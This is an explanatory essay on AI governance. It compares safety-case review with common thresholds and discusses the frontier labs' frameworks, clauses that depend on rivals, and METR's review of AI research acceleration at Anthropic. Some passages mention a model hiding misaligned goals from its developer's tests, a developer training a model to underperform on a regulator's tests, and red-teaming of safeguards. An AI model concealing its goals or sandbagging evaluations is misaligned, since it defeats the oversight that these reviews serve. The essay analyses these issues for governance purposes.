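# Case-by-Case Safety Review or Uniform Thresholds for Competing AI Developers

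## What is a safety case, and what is a common threshold?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Some of their models may be able to help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, so someone has to decide before release whether each model is safe enough. There are two main ways to decide. In case-by-case review, the developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A reviewer then judges that argument on its own claims, methods and evidence. With a common threshold, a regulator or standards body sets one limit or required test result in advance and applies it to every developer.

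The two designs differ mainly in who works out what counts as proof of safety. In a case-by-case review, the developer works this out and has to persuade the reviewer, while under a common threshold, the regulator works it out in advance and the developer has to meet the threshold. The nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil industries have decades of experience with one or both designs, and much of the vocabulary in the AI debate comes from them.

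### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and sketches what each might contain for an imaginary AI model.

The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch, the developer offers a very large model online to anyone with a free account, while a second AI system monitors for misuse and alerts staff. The scope also includes an expiry condition, under which the developer has to write a new case once the model improves beyond a set margin. That margin allows for a year of improvement in the prompts and tools that people build around the model, and for some further training.

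The claim is what the developer sets out to show. Buhl and colleagues call the top-level claim the objective. In their sketch, the objective is that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year.

No test measures that directly, so the developer needs an argument made of smaller claims that together imply the large one. Here the developer argues that the model has none of the dangerous abilities on a list, and that a model without them could not cause a disaster of that size. The evidence for these claims includes test results, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system as an adversary would) and a record of how experts drew up the list.

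British nuclear inspectors use the same chain of claims, arguments and evidence. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for these inspectors, gives the example of a claim that reactor fuel will keep its radioactive products contained in normal operation and in foreseeable faults. An argument might explain why a particular method of analysis is good enough to establish this, and the evidence would be the calculations, experiments and operating records. According to the guide, an important claim usually needs several different kinds of evidence.

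A safety case must explain why the evidence shows that the risk is acceptable, so a folder of good test results or a list of good practices that a developer followed is not enough on its own. The developer also bears the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues have the reviewer start by assuming that the system is unsafe.

### Where the method came from

Safety cases grew out of British industrial regulation, much of which responded to accidents. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a 1957 reactor fire at Windscale led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965.

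The better-known turning point was the destruction of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform operated by Occidental. An explosion and a series of fires on 6 July 1988 destroyed the platform and killed 167 people. Consultants had warned Occidental in 1986 that a prolonged high-pressure gas fire would be almost impossible to fight. But according to a speech given thirty years after the disaster by Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, Occidental's managers had never systematically identified and assessed the hazards, and had relied on "merely a qualitative opinion".

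Officials had inspected Piper Alpha regularly, found faults and successfully prosecuted Occidental, according to the government's statement in the parliamentary record, Hansard (1990). But Cullen complained that the system paid too little attention to how the company managed safety. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) reproduces the first of the inquiry's 106 recommendations, that the law should make operators submit a safety case for each installation. No new installation would start work until the regulator had accepted its case. The new regulations would mostly set goals and let operators decide how to meet them, although the government expected to keep some detailed rules. The regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace safety regulator.

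This history matters for AI because the method changed when it was applied there. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model, whereas an engineer would start the case at the design stage and maintain it until the system retires. They also reject a proposal to turn successful AI safety arguments into fixed standards, because they think the method is meant to produce an argument fitted to one system in one setting. The first objection seems stronger, since a reviewer who sees only the tests of a finished model misses much of what Cullen wanted regulators to look at. If the second objection ruled out fixed rules altogether, it would also apply to the offshore regime, which was meant to keep some alongside the safety cases.

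### Kinds of common threshold

A threshold needs a quantity to measure, and regulators and researchers have four main candidates.

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The best-known compute threshold is in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. *Article 51* (European Commission) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can measure compute easily and forecast it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using it only as a first filter, to pick out models that need a closer look. The EU limit, which dates from 2023, is also becoming outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported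 in April that tens of models would soon pass it.

**Capability thresholds** are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Safeguards are measures that lower the chance that a model causes harm, such as refusal training, monitoring or security. The EU law also contains a loose capability threshold. A model meets it by having high-impact capabilities, as measured by benchmarks and other suitable tools, and compute only creates a presumption that it has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have capability thresholds in their safety policies. But each company defines its own, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out, so they are not common thresholds.

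**Safeguard performance** is how well a model's defences hold up under attack. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a set of known attacks that every frontier model should withstand. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the standard, which FAR.AI built entirely from defences that some developers already use. A model that falls short is open to attacks that its rivals can stop, but one that passes may still have other weaknesses. FAR.AI says explicitly that passing does not certify anything.

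**Estimated risk** combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They consider such limits the most principled because the limits apply to what people care about. But nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI nearly as reliably as engineers estimate the risks of aircraft. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and then basing decisions mainly on those thresholds.

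Thresholds can also work in pairs. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that if a measured danger signal reaches one level, the measured strength of the safeguards must reach another. Both levels are chosen to keep the risk under a stated limit.

### Three things that can be uniform

A regulator can decide separately whether to standardise the level of risk it accepts, the test that developers run and the form of the argument.

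Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has nine numerical targets, the same for every operator, which help its inspectors judge whether a site's risks are under control. But it does not prescribe the format of a safety case, and operators vary widely in how they show that their risks are as low as reasonably practicable.

Developers can share a test without agreeing on an acceptable level of risk. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a safety benchmark that grades every AI system on one scale and gives the top grade to systems that produce unacceptable answers less than 0.1% of the time. The grades don't measure how much real-world harm a system would cause. Safety case templates make only the argument uniform. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes them as reusable blueprints, and two developers could fill in the same blueprint with different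 tests and different ideas of acceptable risk. A demand for "one standard for all developers" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the standard covers the risk, the test or the argument.

### Developers A and B

Two imaginary frontier developers, A and B, each have a model that might help a person with no training in biology make a biological weapon. A argues that its model can't do this. B concedes that its model can, but argues that its safeguards will keep people from using that ability.

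Buhl and colleagues call A's approach an inability argument. A case-by-case reviewer would ask whether A's tests resemble the real task and whether its testers tried hard enough to get the best out of the model. The reviewer would also ask how much users could improve the model by adding tools, and why failing these tests should mean the model is harmless. Such arguments have become harder to make. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says current systems are up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. That does not show that these systems could enable a novice to build a weapon, but A would have to explain the difference between the two abilities.

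B needs a different argument, and the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes one version. B's red-teamers try to get past the safeguards and record how much effort it takes. B feeds the result into a model of how many would-be attackers that much effort would deter or delay, along with estimates of what the AI could do for those who got through. After release, B keeps checking, for example by paying outsiders who report new ways around the safeguards, and strengthens the safeguards if the estimated risk gets too high. The reviewer now has to judge whether the red-teamers were as skilled and patient as real attackers, whether the deterrence model is believable, and how fast B can react.

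Now suppose that a regulator sets common thresholds instead (the numbers are invented). Any model that enables novices to complete more than half of a fixed set of laboratory tasks needs strong safeguards, and safeguards count as strong if an expert team cannot break them in 200 hours. Novices complete 40% of the tasks with A's model, so A needs no further test. A doesn't have to justify the 50% threshold, because the regulator has set it for everyone. Novices complete 70% with B's model, so B must take the second test, which it passes because its safeguards last 250 hours. B's plans for reacting to new attacks don't count, since neither test measures them. A would have got the same result at 5% as at 40%, although a reviewer would probably treat those two models very differently.

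A common limit on estimated risk, by contrast, would still require case-by-case review. If both developers had to show that the yearly chance of a mass-casualty event was below one in ten million, A would base its estimate on ability tests and B on attacks on its safeguards. Someone would still have to decide whether to believe each estimate.

### Comparability, consistency and capture

Two developers' results are comparable if they mean the same thing. A's 40% and B's 250 hours are not comparable, because the first measures what a model can do and the second measures how long its defences last. Results can also be hard to compare when both developers rely on safeguards. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, AI companies have usually measured their safeguards against those of their own previous model, which shows progress but not how they compare with a competitor.

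A review process is consistent if similar evidence gets similar verdicts, regardless of who reviews it or when. If one reviewer accepts A's case in March and a colleague rejects the same case in October, the process is inconsistent. Comparable results do not guarantee consistency, because a reviewer can see identical scores from two companies and still be more lenient with one.

Capture occurs when a regulator or reviewer comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, because reviewers who learn most of what they know about a technology from the companies that build it may gradually adopt those companies' view of what is reasonable.

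Case-by-case review can identify ways a particular system might fail, and it lets developers use whatever methods suit that system, but the verdict depends on the reviewer's judgement and outsiders may struggle to check it. A common threshold applies the same test to every developer and gives the public a clear line, but the test may be out of date, or a developer may find a way to pass without being safe. Buhl and colleagues see openings for regulatory capture in both approaches, since companies can lobby the regulator while it writes a rule, and subjective review leaves room for favours afterwards.

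## How do AI developers set their own safety limits now?

Frontier developers mostly set their own limits in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which risks a developer tests for, what its thresholds are and what it does when a model reaches one. Anthropic adopted the first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared them.

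METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine elements and counts how many of the twelve policies contain each. All twelve have safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Nine have capability thresholds, nine specify how often the company will run its tests and nine set conditions for halting a release. Eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to testing that tries to bring out everything a model can do. Without such testing, a model can fall below a threshold because the testers didn't try hard enough.

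The count shows only whether an element is present, so a vague promise and a strict one score the same. It is also out of date for Anthropic, which rewrote its policy in February 2026, after METR had read the earlier version.

### What the three largest frameworks require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, is in version 3.1, from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a year older. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May 2026 and explains how the company's practices fit Californian and EU rules. However, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

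OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels and has lower "tracked" levels for some risks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical weapons** | Lower level: can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Higher level: can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons. | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human help. | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A tracked level covers significant but less than severe harm. |
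| **Cyberattacks** | No threshold. | High: removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on such targets. | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. |
| **AI research** | Could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. | High: as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research. | Has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. |
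| **Evidence** | Tests of abilities and behaviour, with other evidence as appropriate. For AI research, also the pace of progress. | Test results and expert assessment. | "Early warning" tests and expert assessment, then a closer study if the model reaches an alert threshold. |
| **What follows** | For weapons, the company keeps or strengthens its existing protections. For AI research, it adds security projects, closer monitoring of its own development work and outside review of its risk reports. | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well. | Safeguards and a safety case before outside release. For AI research, also before high-risk use inside Google. |
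| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. | Management, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group. | "The appropriate governance function". |

The biological thresholds look alike, but the companies measure the extra help a model gives against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic gives no baseline for its lower threshold, and for the higher one it uses a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline stops a company from comparing each model with the last and concluding each time that it adds only a little danger. But a model that adds a lot to what people could do in 2021 may add much less to what they could do in 2023, so the choice of year can determine whether it crosses the threshold.

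Developers' limits differ most on cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for a model at that level while it is still in development. Google would require a safety case before releasing a model that reached its cyber threshold. The same finding would not meet any of Anthropic's thresholds, although METR had found cyber operations among the risks in the company's earlier policy. Anthropic addresses some of the risk elsewhere. The company thinks that once a model can automate AI research, its developer should argue that no group of users, even one backed by a powerful state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

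OpenAI's case also shows that a developer can attach a consequence to a threshold before knowing exactly what that consequence involves. In April 2025, a critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities, and had said too little about how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked. Sixteen months later, OpenAI had a model that might be at the Critical level.

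### Where a threshold ends and an argument begins

Google's framework most clearly separates thresholds from case-by-case review. If a model reaches none of the framework's Critical Capability Levels, Google deems the risk acceptable and asks for no further argument. If the model reaches one, staff have to write a safety case, and someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Even the first step, checking whether a model is nearing a critical level, involves judgement. Google sets alert thresholds below the critical levels so that tests flag a model before it becomes dangerous. But when a model reaches an alert threshold, staff may conclude that it is still far from the critical level and move the threshold. This is sensible if the test was too easy, but a company could also do it to avoid the extra work. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some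 level of subjective analysis".

Anthropic began with something closer to fixed thresholds and has moved towards arguments that a model is safe enough. Its 2023 policy specified tests in advance and some details of how to run them, such as how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities. It also defined AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls. In October 2024 the company replaced the prespecified tests with a requirement for an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. It did so because its best tests were changing too often for the board to approve them in advance, and because it worried that fixed tests would miss new risks or raise false alarms. The 2026 rewrite also dropped the lists of controls for future models, because Anthropic had found them "overly rigid". Anthropic now says that, for each threshold, a developer should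 make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely.

Anthropic's reasons are good, but its own records show that fixed rules made failures easier to identify. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. One set of tests was not designed to show the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that none of this had put anyone at much risk, and extended the deadline to six months. It could report these failures because the policy specified a date, a method and a number. A company's failure to make a strong argument is much harder to identify, since people can disagree about what counts as strong. Anthropic itself warns that developers may have very different ideas of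 good risk assessment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes its argument about misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, in eight numbered claims. The third is that severe misalignment running throughout a model's behaviour, and unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it. Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment "unlikely", experiments with deliberately adversarial training make it "somewhat unlikely", the particular training methods make it "somewhat unlikely", and the company's behavioural tests make it "unlikely". These reasons add up to "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent. If the model could hide its goals from every method that Anthropic has used so far, the first and fourth reasons might fail together. A test score would not depend on combining reasons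 in this way, but readers could not learn from it that a model might be hiding its goals.

### A threshold met on expectation

Automated AI research is the hardest of the three risks to turn into a threshold. If AI systems speed up AI research, every other dangerous ability could arrive sooner, and a company needs to notice before this happens. In February 2026, Anthropic said in discussing its model Claude Opus 4.6 that it was becoming difficult to rule out having crossed the threshold it used at the time, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

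The company has since revised the definition twice. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which could mean either that AI was improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In April Anthropic specified the first meaning. The difference is large, because doubling researchers' output does not necessarily double the rate of progress. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Fitting two years of progress into one would then mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

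In July Anthropic also decided that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress is flat, with other sources of improvement running out. It excluded this case because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The current wording has the company act when it observes "or expects" a doubling. Anthropic used the second half of that phrase in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026. It said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. (METR, with access to internal data, had estimated five days earlier that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks.)

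Google's equivalent threshold applies to a model that "has been used" to accelerate AI development and has sped it up substantially. Read literally, the threshold would not cover a speed-up that is only expected, although that expectation might set off one of Google's alerts. Two companies with identical evidence could therefore truthfully give different answers about whether they had reached their limit. Anthropic's wording seems safer, because a company that waits to observe runaway progress may have little time left to respond. But outsiders can check an observation more easily than a forecast, and a company could skew a forecast in its own favour.

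Crossing the threshold required Anthropic to add the extra security, monitoring and review in the table, but not to stop. It also made outside review compulsory for any risk report on such models if the report was too heavily redacted for the public to assess. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic went further at the end of the month by pausing the general release of new advanced models. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) also reported a delay in training. The company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described its actions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as voluntary and unilateral first steps towards rules he wants for the whole industry.

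### Who judges the argument

At all three companies, the company's own staff decide whether its argument is good enough. Anthropic names the two jobs responsible, but Google does not say who its "appropriate governance function" is. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, calls the new section on governance "thin". At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

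OpenAI has since described a more demanding procedure for deciding whether to continue a training run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that a developer should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because OpenAI doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

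*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how a training run is reviewed under OpenAI's guidelines. After the training team writes its case, another staff member writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

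The dissenting report makes someone responsible for finding what the authors missed, and the written reply makes those findings harder to ignore. The veto lets any one reviewer stop the run, whereas if a single executive decided, a worried colleague would have to persuade that executive. But the reviewers all answer to the same company and face the same pressure to keep up with its rivals. OpenAI was still introducing the procedure when it published the guidelines.

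### Limits that depend on rivals

All three companies allow for the possibility that a rival will be less careful, OpenAI most explicitly. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

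Google compares its models with other public models as part of its ordinary assessment of misuse. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google says "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It may also recommend less security for a model whose abilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. Google doesn't promise to disclose when it relies on these comparisons. For AI research, it does not list rivals' models among the factors for judging safeguards on use, but it still allows the comparison for security.

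Anthropic's clause concerns whether to go ahead at all. The company may argue that its models add relatively little risk, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If that argument is a major factor in a decision, the risk report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The clause does not directly permit weaker safeguards, and Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its current protections against weapons misuse whatever other companies do.

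There is a reasonable case for clauses like these. Safeguards sometimes block legitimate users, such as biologists and security researchers, and a safeguard achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The case holds only if attackers can easily switch between models and the rival's model is as capable.

Suppose developer B's safeguards took an expert team more than 200 hours to break, and a rival, C, releases an equally capable model with safeguards that anyone can get past in an hour. Most would-be attackers will now use C's model, so B can argue that cutting its own safeguards to 50 hours adds almost no risk. A third company, D, makes the same calculation and settles on 40 hours. Then C fixes its model. B's and D's models are now the easiest routes to a weapon, even though their safeguards haven't changed in the meantime. C's fix made B's argument false, although it had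 been true when B made it.

The companies may also find it hard to return to their original standards. If B alone returns to 200 hours, attackers can use D's model instead, so B gains little safety, and the same is true for D. Each company can correctly say that its own contribution is small while the total risk stays high. The fixed baselines in the companies' biological thresholds help prevent this kind of drift when the companies measure what a model can do, but the rival clauses still allow it when they decide how much protection the model needs.

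The clauses also depend on B knowing how good C's safeguards are. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether its own commitments about competitors apply.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a safety limit that did not depend on what other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) ruled out training or releasing any model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, in practice, the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

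Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, released on 24 February. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If one careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

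Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for the model's safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither covers the case where several companies are level and at least one is careless. A promise to pause would disadvantage Anthropic most in that case, which is probably also the one outsiders most wanted the promise to cover. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which leaves the decision to its executives at the time.

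GovAI, which researches AI governance, worried that other companies would use the change to justify weakening their own commitments. The change was still drawing criticism in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers gave the February decision as one of their reasons, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

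Anthropic's argument is strongest against a long pause by one company with close rivals. The company's own pause in November suggests that the argument is weaker against a short one. OpenAI says it has also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, even though this hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). So a leading developer can still stop for a while despite competition. But outsiders no longer have a promise, made in advance, that they could hold Anthropic to.

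Anthropic and OpenAI both now want limits that would also apply to their rivals. Anthropic says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. OpenAI has called for shared thresholds, with developers required to show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further. It wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but it has not proposed a numerical threshold or a way to pass.

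## What does case-by-case review reveal?

The main argument for case-by-case review is that it gives the reviewer information that a common threshold would miss. Buhl and colleagues made this argument for frontier AI in 2024, comparing safety cases with specific rules on how developers must assess and reduce risk. They concluded that the better approach depends on the circumstances. Safety cases look better when experts can't say which precise actions would make a system safe, and when developers know far more than regulators. They thought both conditions probably hold for frontier AI. They also conceded that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in industries that have long used them, although most practitioners think they do.

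### Why a fixed test can miss things

A developer usually knows its own system best. It employs more AI specialists than the regulator, it sees each model first, and its staff have practical knowledge that is hard to write down. A regulator that sets a threshold has to decide in advance which measurements matter, with less of this knowledge. Buhl and colleagues add that a rule gives developers no incentive to find safety methods better than the ones it specifies.

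Safeguards also differ in kind. The imaginary regulator requires safeguards to hold out against an expert team for 200 hours, but one developer might let only vetted laboratories ask its model about dangerous biology. If the regulator gives its testers a vetted account, they may get what they want in an hour, because the model is supposed to answer vetted users. If it doesn't, they may never get in, and the developer passes easily. Neither result shows how hard it would be for a criminal to pose as a laboratory or steal a laboratory's password. A reviewer who read the developer's argument would see that the safeguard depended on the vetting, and could ask for tests of that.

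A fixed test also encourages developers to train their models to pass it. Developer A could train its model to do badly on the type of laboratory task the regulator uses, cutting its score from 60% to 40% while leaving it just as useful for other dangerous work. The regulator can make this harder by keeping its tests secret and changing them often. A case-by-case reviewer can go further and choose new tests after reading the developer's argument. But a developer can also tailor a safety case to the reviewer, and Buhl and colleagues accept that inadequate cases will sometimes pass.

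### Assumptions that a reviewer can attack

A written argument lets reviewers see which assumptions its conclusion depends on. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used one of its models. In a May review, METR (2026) said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR thought the survey's sample was too small and criticised how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR could make these objections because Anthropic had explained how it got from the survey to its conclusion, and would have had much less to examine if Anthropic had reported only a passing test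 result.

Writing down the assumptions also helps when one of them fails. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen what people ask a model and what it answers. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". Because the estimate depended on the classifiers, the company could see what had to change, but its argument had not helped it notice the gap sooner.

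Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases have so far made poor use of the method. In one published example, they found a claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, with evidence but no argument linking the evidence to the claim. Without that argument, the underlying assumptions are left unstated, so reviewers can't challenge them.

Their larger complaint is that most AI safety cases rest on tests of a finished model. Aerospace engineers consider an aircraft safe mainly because of the careful decisions that went into its design, though they also run tests, such as checking what happens when a bird hits a propeller. In AI, such decisions might include changing a model's training to limit what it can do with weapons. Before building a new type of model, managers might also ask whether its reasoning would become harder to follow. Without such work during development, Feakins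 and colleagues warn, a safety case may become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision someone has already made.

An AI developer's record of its training decisions would prove less about safety than an aircraft maker's record of its design decisions. Engineers understand why a particular design keeps a plane in the air, but AI developers don't yet know which training decisions reliably make a model safe. The developer's record would still show whether anyone had thought about a hazard before the release date was close.

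### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on training and staffing, and forecasts for a future model. METR also held about fifteen interviews with staff. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

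METR's access had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 times or three times the old rate would not have surprised them. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each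 model's score, and other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the second explanation is right, such tuning already distorts comparisons between developers, even on benchmarks that no regulator uses as a limit.

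Results from unreleased models made it much harder to believe that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old pace, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Public models alone had left that explanation open. Including the newer internal models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But this advantage came from access to the internal models, and a regulator could gain it without case-by-case review by requiring every developer to report the same scores for its own internal models.

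A uniform reporting rule would have been less useful for finding out why progress had sped up. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR judged that causes other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. It called this judgement very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

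In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff also said that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how this can be consistent with only a doubling of progress. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows at its usual pace, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If it matters as much as their labour, making them *x* times as fast speeds up the discovery of better algorithms by only the square root of *x*, so they would have to work four to nine times as fast (2² to 3²). Cotra put the current figure closer to ten, because the easiest ideas get used up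 first. The calculation depends on a very simple model of research, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Still, it shows how much a reviewer has to work out before using a score to judge whether AI has doubled the pace of progress.

### The August risk report

METR also checked what Anthropic had already told the public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

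In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version, which METR also read. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

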